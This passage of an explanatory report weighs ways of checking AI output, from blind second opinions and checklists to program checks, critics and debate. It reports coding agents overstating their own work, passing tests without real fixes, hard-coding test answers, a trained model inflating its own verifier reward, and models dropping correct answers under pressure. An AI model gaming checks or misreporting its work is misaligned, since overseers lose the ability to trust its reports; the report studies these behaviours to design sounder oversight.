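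If anything, the evidence on final accuracy points the other way. In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians did slightly better overall when the model went first, though the difference could be chance. They did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was probably not chance. A review of 52 clinical studies by Peng Liu and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), found that clinicians who saw the case and the AI's output together did better than those who answered first. One reason may be that people stick to an answer once they have given it. In the X-ray experiment, participants who answered first seem to have revised only about 5% of the findings on which the AI disagreed with them.

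These results conflict less than they appear to. When a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more closely, including automation bias, will raise their average score but make them worse at catching the model's errors. A clinic with one physician per case that wants the best average result may benefit from showing the model's answer early. If the physician is there as a safeguard against the model, they should commit to an answer before seeing the model's, because agreement from someone who has already seen the model's answer is weak evidence that it is right.

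The model should not see the physician's answer either. It should get only the case, in a new session, and the hospital should compare the two answers only after both are recorded. This adds very little delay, since the model's answer can be ready before the physician has finished reading. It also produces the counts needed for Amoei and colleagues' audit, so the hospital can keep measuring how many errors the physician and the model share.

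If the physician and the model answer separately, someone has to settle their disagreements. Leaving that to the original physician brings back the problem that people rarely revise their first answer, and automatically deferring to the model removes the physician's check on it. Amoei and colleagues would send each disagreement to an independent second clinician. Zöller and colleagues similarly suggest calling in further experts only when the physician and the models disagree or the physician is unsure. In the invented hospital, at least 140 of the 1,000 cases would go to the second clinician. At most 15 errors would pass because the physician and the model agreed on them, compared with 75 if the hospital used the model alone. The second clinician would also get some of the disputed cases wrong.

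The person who settles a disagreement should probably see both answers without knowing which came from the model. None of these trials tested this, but the reasoning is the same as for the blind verification that the Mayfield panel recommended, and it would limit both deference to the model and distrust of it. The hospital should also have someone check a random sample of the cases on which physician and model agree, because errors they share would otherwise go undetected.

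Using a third opinion to settle disagreements between a person and a model depends on having people who are about as accurate as the model. When the model is much more accurate, another person as skilled as the first adds little, and it is better to settle disagreements with evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgment, such as another laboratory test or a recalculation.

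## Do checklists and mechanical checks work on model output?

Recalculating a sum takes little skill, but someone has to remember to do it, so institutions use checklists. The best-studied example is the World Health Organization's checklist for surgical teams.

### The surgical checklist

The WHO checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them when the patient enters the operating room, just before the operation, and at the end. Team members confirm aloud, for example, that the patient has had antibiotics and that the equipment is there.

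*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) describes a pilot at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist, and in 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with the three months after, with over 100,000 operations in each period. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence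 interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so a modest benefit is possible, but not a halving like the one in the pilot.

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, a Harvard safety researcher, responded to the study in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* (Gillespie and Marshall, 2015) reviewed other studies, in which adherence to the last part of the checklist ranged from 2% to 93%.

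Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, blame Ontario's result on a hasty introduction with "little organized implementation". They contrast it with South Carolina, where a sustained programme cut deaths by 22%. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or education programme, so a lack of training can't fully explain the result, though poor training might.

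The benefit may also be smaller than the pilot found. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies of the checklist, only four of which had a control group over the same period. Many hospitals introduced team training at the same time, so the checklist's effect is hard to isolate. Deaths fell significantly in four of the 18 studies that counted them, and none of those four was in a developed country. However, in a randomised trial in Norway, the share of patients with complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

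The checklist probably helps most when it gets a team to take a step it would otherwise have skipped. A completed form is weak evidence that the checklist had this effect.

### Which part does a model need?

Gillespie and Marshall describe two ways the checklist works on people. It reminds them of steps they might forget, and it gets the team talking, which makes it easier for junior staff to speak up.

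Models skip steps, even though they don't get tired and can keep a whole checklist in context. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding agent whose instructions told it to "Run required checks; fix failures". Ten of the 91 real tasks involved changing code, and in seven of those the agent never ran the programs that look for common coding errors. Sen replaced the instruction with one that lists the relevant file types and gives the exact command to run.

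Precise wording may still not be enough. Another of Sen's instructions told the agent to start every task by reading a file of project rules. A more forceful version worked better in tests, but the agent never read the file in 92% of the 91 real tasks. An even stricter version reached 100% compliance in tests, but the previous version had also done better in tests than in real use. Having the software around the agent run the command and reject the work until it passes is safer, because the check then doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

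A model has no junior colleagues who are afraid to speak up, so it doesn't need a checklist to encourage them. But the conversation in the operating room also means that someone who didn't do the work often confirms each item, and this matters for models too. The timing of the conversation also matters. A British anaesthetist told Turley and colleagues that the team now discusses blood loss before each case, because once the patient is unconscious it is too late to wait an hour for matched blood. A check on an agent likewise has to happen before the agent sends the payment or publishes the page.

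### When the model ticks its own list

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports what it has done, which amounts to ticking its own checklist. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports, from real conversations between programmers and coding agents, with the records of what the agents had done. It found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 contained three or more.

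The true share may be higher, because Yang and colleagues did not count claims they could not confirm or refute from the records. But the conversations come from programmers who chose to share logs from public projects, and agents may report differently elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success was the most common problem, at 69.3%. This set favours errors that users noticed, so the proportions may differ among errors that nobody spotted.

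The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the changes never reached the project that needed them. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", when the health check had examined the old version. A third ran a program that looks for faults in code, but kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked. It then reported "All clean", although that line can also appear when the program finds faults.

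In each case, the agent took a step that usually leads to success, then reported that it had succeeded. The mistakes would be hard to spot from the report alone, and a model tends to be lenient towards work it has just produced. A tick from the agent that did the work is therefore little use as a safeguard, although a checker can still use it to see which claims to look up.

### When another model ticks it

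Yang and colleagues also built a detector for unfaithful claims. It gives another model, GPT-6 Astra, the report and the record of the agent's work, along with the kinds of false claims to look for. The model must judge each claim separately and cite evidence from the record. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

They scored both methods with a measure called F1:

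F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Of the claims the detector flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful (its precision), and it flagged 87.0% of all unfaithful claims (its recall), which gives an F1 of 88.9%. Its F1 for recognising faithful claims was 97.2%. The average of the two F1 scores (macro-F1) was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple question.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of what happened to the 2,356 claims in the test, about 484 of which were unfaithful.

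| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 289 | 195 | 78 |
| Detector | 421 | 63 | 42 |

The detector missed about a third as many unfaithful claims as the simple question did, and it raised fewer false alarms. Part of the improvement may come from telling the model what to look for, as a checklist does, but the experiment did not test this separately from the other differences. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. Still, this is one of the better results for a model used as a checker, probably because the detector had the work records and did not have to rely on the report.

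Developers also use checklists to train models. In Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, a language model turns each request into a list of yes-or-no questions, and a second model, the verifier, answers them for each response. The reward is the share of questions that get a yes:

reward = items judged satisfied ÷ all items

One training method rewards a model according to the fraction of a user's requirements that its response meets. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements gets a reward of 2/3. This training raised a small model's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9 to between 84.2 and 85.0, depending on the verifier. When an exact program did the checking, the score reached 88.9.

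Some of the checklist items were bad. "Is the response engaging?" tests for something the user never requested. Asking whether the response mentions Paris and has three bullet points combines two requirements, so a "no" doesn't show which one failed. Other lists split a requirement too finely or left one out. These faults made a large difference to the scores. In shorter runs with the same verifier, the model scored 75.1 with lists it had written itself before training, 82.4 with lists from a stronger model, and 85.9 with lists of the true requirements.

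The choice of verifier mattered even more. When the model being trained also acted as the verifier, its score fell from 73.9 to 55.1. It could raise its reward by answering yes more often, without writing better responses. Dash and colleagues prevented this by also training the model on correctly marked examples and penalising lenient answers, but it still reached only 77.0, in a shorter run.

Separate verifiers had weaknesses too. Dash and colleagues compared the judgements of two verifiers with those of an exact program. The smaller verifier passed 87.3% of the requirements that a response had met, but caught only 71.7% of those it had not. The larger one caught 71.2%, so both passed more than a quarter of the unmet requirements.

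The opposite mistake, rejecting an item that is fine, matters more as a list gets longer. Suppose a response meets all five requirements on a list, and the smaller verifier has an 87.3% chance of passing each one. If its errors are independent, the response passes all five only 51% of the time (0.873⁵). That is tolerable in training, where the response still receives most of its reward. But a deployer that blocked every output with a failed item would block about half of the sound ones.

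Clearer checklist items might reduce both kinds of error. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a pointer to the relevant part of the conversation, a condition for passing and examples of failure. One item, about a user whose van would cost more than their $500 target, passes only if the assistant's final reply offers at least one way to lower the cost and does not go on to write the advertising caption. Two judges are more likely to agree on whether a reply meets this condition than on whether it was helpful. Training with these checklists improved a small model by 8 to 12 points on three tests of tool use, but this does not show how much the pointers and conditions contributed.

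### When a program runs the check

A few lines of code can count bullet points exactly, without a language model. Dash and colleagues used such counts to tell when their verifiers were wrong. Code can check many other requirements in a similar way.

| Check | What the program compares | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Test | What the software does with the expected result | Behaviour that no test covers |
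| Record matching | A claim with a log, ledger or inventory | Whether the record is complete |
| Source lookup | A quotation, name or date with the source | Whether the source is right |
| Proof checker | Each step of a proof with the rules of logic | Whether the theorem is the one people wanted |

These checks give the same result whether the author is careless, dishonest or confused, and however confident the report sounds. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held only ten files, and a program that counted the files would have returned ten.

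A program is also less likely than a second model to share the first model's misconceptions, but this advantage shrinks if a model writes the program. An agent that misunderstands a request can write a test that repeats the misunderstanding, and its work will then pass.

Mathematics has the strictest checks of this kind. To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the intended one, but that usually means reading one statement and a few definitions rather than the whole proof.

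Mechanical checks can save reviewers a lot of work. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code. Mathematicians had to go through the arguments in the other 400 or so. A tired reader can miss a slip like the sign error behind the three withdrawn manuscripts, but a proof checker will reject the proof if the wrong sign makes a step invalid.

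Few institutions can formally prove their work correct, but most can use a program to check parts of it, such as totals, dates, quotations and whether a cited document exists. That leaves reviewers more time for questions that need judgement.

### Passing the check without doing the job

A program checks only what it is written to check. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often collect text and send it in batches, and a "flush" command sends the collected text immediately. One part of Django ignored this command, and Gao had two small open models try to fix the bug.

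One of the models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, made the software flush automatically after every piece of text but left the flush command broken. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The automatic flushes were enough to pass. The repair also made the software crash when it sent text to anything without a flush function. The other model, Devstral Small 2, fixed the command properly and also passed, so the test result did not distinguish the two repairs.

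An agent can also prevent a check from running. In another of Gao's cases, the agent's edit stopped the software from starting, so neither of the requested sets of tests could run. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. A deployer should count a test that did not run as a failure, and use the test's own record to confirm that it ran.

Passing tests that the agent can see is especially weak evidence of how its work will perform on anything else. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents to order. They gave the builder a written description of what the customer wanted and two example cases for each agent, then tested the finished agent on six hidden cases. On tasks that started from scratch, agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples at the end of development averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

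The hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out, so this gap does not mean that the builders cheated. They may have stopped working once the examples passed. Telling them to test their work changed their scores, but the scores stayed low. A hospital or bank could likewise accept incomplete work if it gives an agent a few sample cases and approves the result once those cases pass.

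Some agents cheat. An agent can, for instance, write software that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates in ordinary work may be quite different, but the range shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. Even at 0.8%, an agent would cheat on about eight of every 1,000 tasks.

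Mechanical checks therefore have to stay independent of the agent. The agent should not be able to edit the tests or the records, and some of the test cases should stay hidden from it. The final check should run on a clean copy of the work, outside the agent's control. Using the checks as training rewards adds another risk. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it, in which case the detector's score would improve but the reports would not.

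### A worked checklist

Suppose a city council has an AI agent update the online calculator that tells residents how much housing support they can get, and write a note explaining the change to staff. The council could check both against the following list before publishing either.

| Item | Evidence | Who or what verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator uses the new rates | The official table of rates | A program compares every rate |
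| It gives the right amounts | 50 cases worked out by staff and hidden from the agent | A program runs all 50 |
| Its other functions still work | The full test log for the final version | A program, which counts any test that did not run as a failure |
| Every quotation in the note is genuine and supports the claim | A link and the exact passage | A program finds the passage, then a member of staff reads it |
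| The agent's report matches what it did | The complete record of its work | A second model flags doubtful claims, and a member of staff checks those and a random sample of the rest |
| The change is what the council asked for | The original request and a few typical cases, before and after | The manager responsible for housing support |

The council's own system should run the programs and block publication until every item has passed. The agent can run the same tests, except the hidden cases, while it works, but its statement that they passed does not count. After publication, a program should confirm that the live website is running the version the council approved, since a mismatch was the error behind the "deployed and healthy" report.

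Half of the items need no human judgement once staff have set them up. The 50 cases take the most preparation, but the council can reuse them for the next model or change, as long as staff keep them hidden and update the expected amounts when rates change.

The council should also record what each item catches. Surgical teams told Turley and colleagues that they had added items after accidents. One team had removed a question about whether anyone had checked the anaesthetic machine, because checking it was already someone's job. If the second model's flags are nearly always false alarms, staff will probably stop reading them carefully, and the council should rewrite or drop that item.

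## Does adversarial review find a model's errors?

A program can check a total or a quotation, but usually not whether an argument is sound. To test an argument, institutions often have someone other than its author challenge it. The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and kept it until 1983. Courts let each side cross-examine the other's witnesses. Journals send papers to other scientists for peer review, and companies hire red teams, groups that try to break into their systems or defeat their plans.

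In adversarial review, a person can challenge a model's answer, or a model can look for faults in someone else's work. Two models can also argue against each other while a third party judges.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

An institution can wait for someone to disagree or assign someone to do it. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, ran two experiments on whether assigned dissent works differently from sincere dissent, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. They all favoured a low award, and the messages they received from the other three members of their group were scripted. For some participants, one of the three argued sincerely for a high award. For others, that person gave the same arguments as a devil's advocate appointed by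 the experimenter. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

In the second experiment, participants discussed a management problem and then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. A devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument.

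Neither experiment used a task with a correct answer, so they show how people think after hearing dissent but not whether they make fewer mistakes. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a task with a correct answer. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. A group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew.

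| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, while the others talked for 15, and they brought up more of the information. So even a dissenter who is wrong can help, although the difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant.

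This experiment had no devil's advocates, but Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey used them in an earlier one with 201 employees and managers. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

Assigned dissent still seems better than none. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, though with more personal friction. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that earlier research found assigned dissent more beneficial than methods without conflict.

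Nemeth argues that sincere dissent works better than role-played dissent because nobody can persuade a person who is playing a part, and only a dissenter with conviction makes others consider that they might be wrong. The pilot experiment suggests it also works better because people who really disagree often know something the others don't.

A reviewer's conviction matters when an objection has to change someone's mind, but much less when someone can check the objection. If a red team gets into a company's payroll system, the system has a security flaw, whether or not the team expected to find one. The reviewer's information matters in both cases, and telling a model to object gives it no new information.

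### Challenging a model's answer

The simplest challenge is to tell a model that its answer looks wrong. A human witness who changes their story under cross-examination loses credibility, so one who is honest and certain has good reason not to change it, which makes a change revealing. A model has no credibility to protect, and a sycophantic one will change its answer whether it was right or wrong.

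Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured how well ten models tell good corrections from bad ones. Each model answered 600 multiple-choice questions (555 for the seven models whose existing records the study reused). If the model was right, a simulated user then suggested a wrong answer. If it was wrong, the user suggested the right one. Nee and colleagues call the difference between the two reactions selectivity:

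selectivity = *U* − *F*

*U* is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after a right suggestion, and *F* is the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong one. Selectivity is *U* minus *F*. GPT-4o had the highest selectivity, at 71.6 points. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, adopted every suggestion, so its *U* and *F* were both 100% and its selectivity was zero. A test that measured only *U* would have given it a perfect score.

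The table shows what these rates would produce over 1,000 questions if a user disputed every answer and happened to suggest the right one whenever the model was wrong.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Share of changes that were corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 953 | 45 | 28 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 929 | 180 | 58 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 833 | 69 | 133 | 66% |
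| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 729 | 347 | 270 | 44% |
| Gemma3-4B | 651 | 325 | 125 | 28% |

For four of the five models, most changes made the answer worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely adopted a wrong suggestion, but so many of its original answers were right that even these few errors outnumbered its corrections. A user who knew enough to dispute mainly the wrong answers would get better results, but the improvement would come from the user's knowledge, and the model's agreement would add little.

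How much the agreement adds depends on the ratio of the two rates:

odds that the first answer was wrong, after the change = odds before × (*U* ÷ *F*)

For GPT-4o, the ratio is about 9.6, so a change of answer is fairly good evidence of an error. The ratio is 2.1 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For SmolLM3-3B it is 1, so a change isn't evidence either way. For Gemma3-4B it is 0.7, so a change makes it slightly more likely that the first answer was right.

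Models can also resist correction too much. GPT-4o mini abandoned only 3.9% of its right answers after a wrong suggestion, but it also accepted only 31.6% of right suggestions. It abandoned right answers much more often when Nee and colleagues had users offer no alternative and merely express doubt or claim that an expert disagreed. GPT-4o mini answered 79.1% of questions correctly at first, but only 29.8% correctly both at first and after all three kinds of challenge. It must therefore have lost more than half of its right answers to doubt or an appeal to authority, although some of these may be replies that did not clearly state an option.

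Other recent experiments measured how often models change their answers under pressure, without new evidence. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) repeated the comparison with eight models of different sizes. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters abandoned right answers at 3.9 times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. The two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the ratio was 0.7 in the largest model, which had 14 billion.

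A model that is usually right becomes less accurate even if it changes right and wrong answers at equal rates, because it has more right answers to lose. The estimates for wrong answers also come from few cases, so the figure of 0.7 is uncertain.

These models are small or old, and less detail is available on the leading ones. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models in about 760,000 trials, each paired with a control in which the user did not challenge the model. How easily a model gave way to a user who asserted the opposite answer barely predicted how easily it gave way to one who only questioned it. Models changed their answers several times more often on questions they were nearly undecided on, but they also changed answers they had been certain of. When a question had a right answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while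 another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

A reviewer should therefore judge a changed answer by the reason given for it, not by the change itself. If the model points to a wrong figure in the third line, the reviewer can check that line. If it only apologises and gives another answer, the reviewer has learned little and should ask the question again in a new session, without mentioning any doubts. A deployer can also challenge some answers already known to be right, to test how reliable the model's revisions are.

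### Models as peer reviewers

A young scientist may hesitate to criticise a famous one, and studies of human peer review have found that reviewers favour prestigious authors. Models might be better at criticising prestigious authors, since they have no careers at stake.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, on 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference after the models' training had ended. Each paper appeared in three versions: one with the authors' names and institutions removed, one with authors from highly ranked universities, and one with authors from obscure institutions that Alharbi had made up. The changes made almost no difference. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, and neither model found more errors in one version than in another.

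But the models' scores were lenient for every group of papers, including the rejected ones. Their averages ranged from 7.0 to 8.1, while human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8.

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. In one paper, the abstract claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results section still gave 2.25. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures.

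| Reviewer and material | Errors found, ordinary request | Errors found, told to cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Giving the models the figures did not help them find errors, and under the ordinary request they found errors less well. It also raised the scores they gave, by 0.1 to 0.2 points for Pixtral and 0.5 to 0.9 for Qwen. When the models did not have the figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway.

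Both models are well behind the current leaders, and no human reviewers looked for the same errors, so 12% may not be as bad as it seems. Pixtral also proposed the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, although Alharbi rechecked 63 of those judgements and agreed with 92%. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer needs more than freedom from social pressure to be critical. The instruction to cross-check helped because it gave the models a specific task, as a checklist does.

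Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found no sign that the nine open models they tested were less confident about their worst reviews. The models scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did, and rated their own confidence at 8 to 9 out of 10 however far off they were. Their scores were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower, and by about one point or less on papers rated 7 or higher. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would do about as well on the highly rated papers, so the smaller errors there don't show that the models can recognise good papers.

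Human scores are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality. Akella and colleagues found that the models' scores matched later measures of impact, such as citations, better than they matched the human scores. However, the models may have learned from their training data which papers became well known. Alharbi avoided that problem by using new submissions.

Models can also find fault with correct work. In Tanveer's experiment on self-review, a small model flagged 18 of 52 correct solutions. A deployer that uses a model as a critic should therefore test it on correct work as well as flawed work.

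### Two models and a judge

If one model is an unreliable critic, a second one could answer it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge who could not solve a problem might still follow an argument about one disputed step. The three researchers assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage.

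Adversarial review can fail if a debater builds an argument so long or tangled that nobody can find the flaw in it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes theoretical work on rules that would prevent such obfuscated arguments. Most experiments have used short debates, where this problem matters less.

The judge is essential because the debaters don't seem to notice when they are losing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between different models and privately asked each side how likely it was to win. The two figures should add up to about 100%, but the models gave themselves a 72.9% chance on average after their opening speeches and 83.3% after their closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up putting their own chances at 75% or higher. Even when models knew they were debating a copy of themselves, with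 exactly even chances, their estimates rose from 50% to 57.1%.

Human college debaters are overconfident too, with an average confidence of 65% in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite. But a model's confidence rose after it read its opponent's case, which suggests that having to argue for a position makes a model more confident in it. The models' confidence therefore doesn't help decide which side is right.

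In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 human participants and several model judges, in one of the largest recent experiments.

1. The judge saw two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, one true and one false, chose one and gave a confidence figure.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each received one of the statements to defend.
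3. Both wrote an argument of up to 100 words at the same time, without seeing what the other was writing.
4. They did this three times, and from the second round on could answer the other's earlier arguments.
5. The judge read the whole exchange and chose again.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single model, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy.

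Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate therefore corrected some errors, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group had only 92 judges, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. This group also started lower than the consultancy group. Simply making its judges unsure and having them guess again would also have raised their accuracy towards 50%, though not beyond it.

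Combining the votes of several people who have read the same debate gives stronger evidence. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate before giving their final answers did not help. The judges' confidence was also informative, since those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

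Model judges gained less. Most of them already knew more about the subjects than the human participants did, so there was less to gain.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

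Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma's first answers were fairly accurate, but its accuracy fell to about chance after it read a skilled argument for each side.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss their verdicts. They gave some judges a true general belief about the subject and others a false one. In panels of copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 17.7% of the time. These judges mostly followed the majority. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, the pattern was reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When the judges are copies of one model, it is better to collect their votes without discussion.

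### When debate beats a plain second opinion

In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend a falsehood, so half of the dissent was assigned. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested something closer to sincere dissent. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution and decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

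Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and wrong ones. They also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself rather than just summarising what the others had written.

| Debating model and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, proposer only | Judge checked for itself, with debate |
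|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to rely on, which resembles automation bias in people. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking always occurred together, we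 can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

A single statement from the critic gave the full benefit of a debate, and the rounds of rebuttal that followed added nothing measurable. Letting the judge question the debaters, the nearest thing to cross-examination, also made no significant difference in a preliminary test.

Debate has less advantage over a second opinion than these gains suggest. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. A deployer could have got almost the same result by skipping the judge and using the critic's verdict, which is a second opinion from another session of the same model.

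Debate should do better than this when the judge can contribute something the critic can't. The judge may have records the models have not seen, or may be a person who is responsible for the decision and needs to understand the objection. Debate also helps when the debaters can point to evidence the judge would not have found alone. In the earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

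If neither condition holds, debate probably uses more resources than a second opinion and achieves no more. It can do harm if the judge is easily swayed, as Gemma was. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may also learn to exploit the biases of human judges.

For most deployers, a short adversarial review makes sense. A capable model reads the work in a new session, is free to find nothing wrong, and must give the location of each fault and the evidence for it. Someone else then checks each objection before anyone changes the work. For example, if the critic objects that a later court overturned a ruling cited in a model's legal memo, a lawyer can check that in a few minutes, and the critic's sincerity doesn't matter. If the critic only writes that the reasoning in the second part is weak, the lawyer still has to judge the reasoning and also has a second confident text to read.

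## What does an exam or a licence show about a model?

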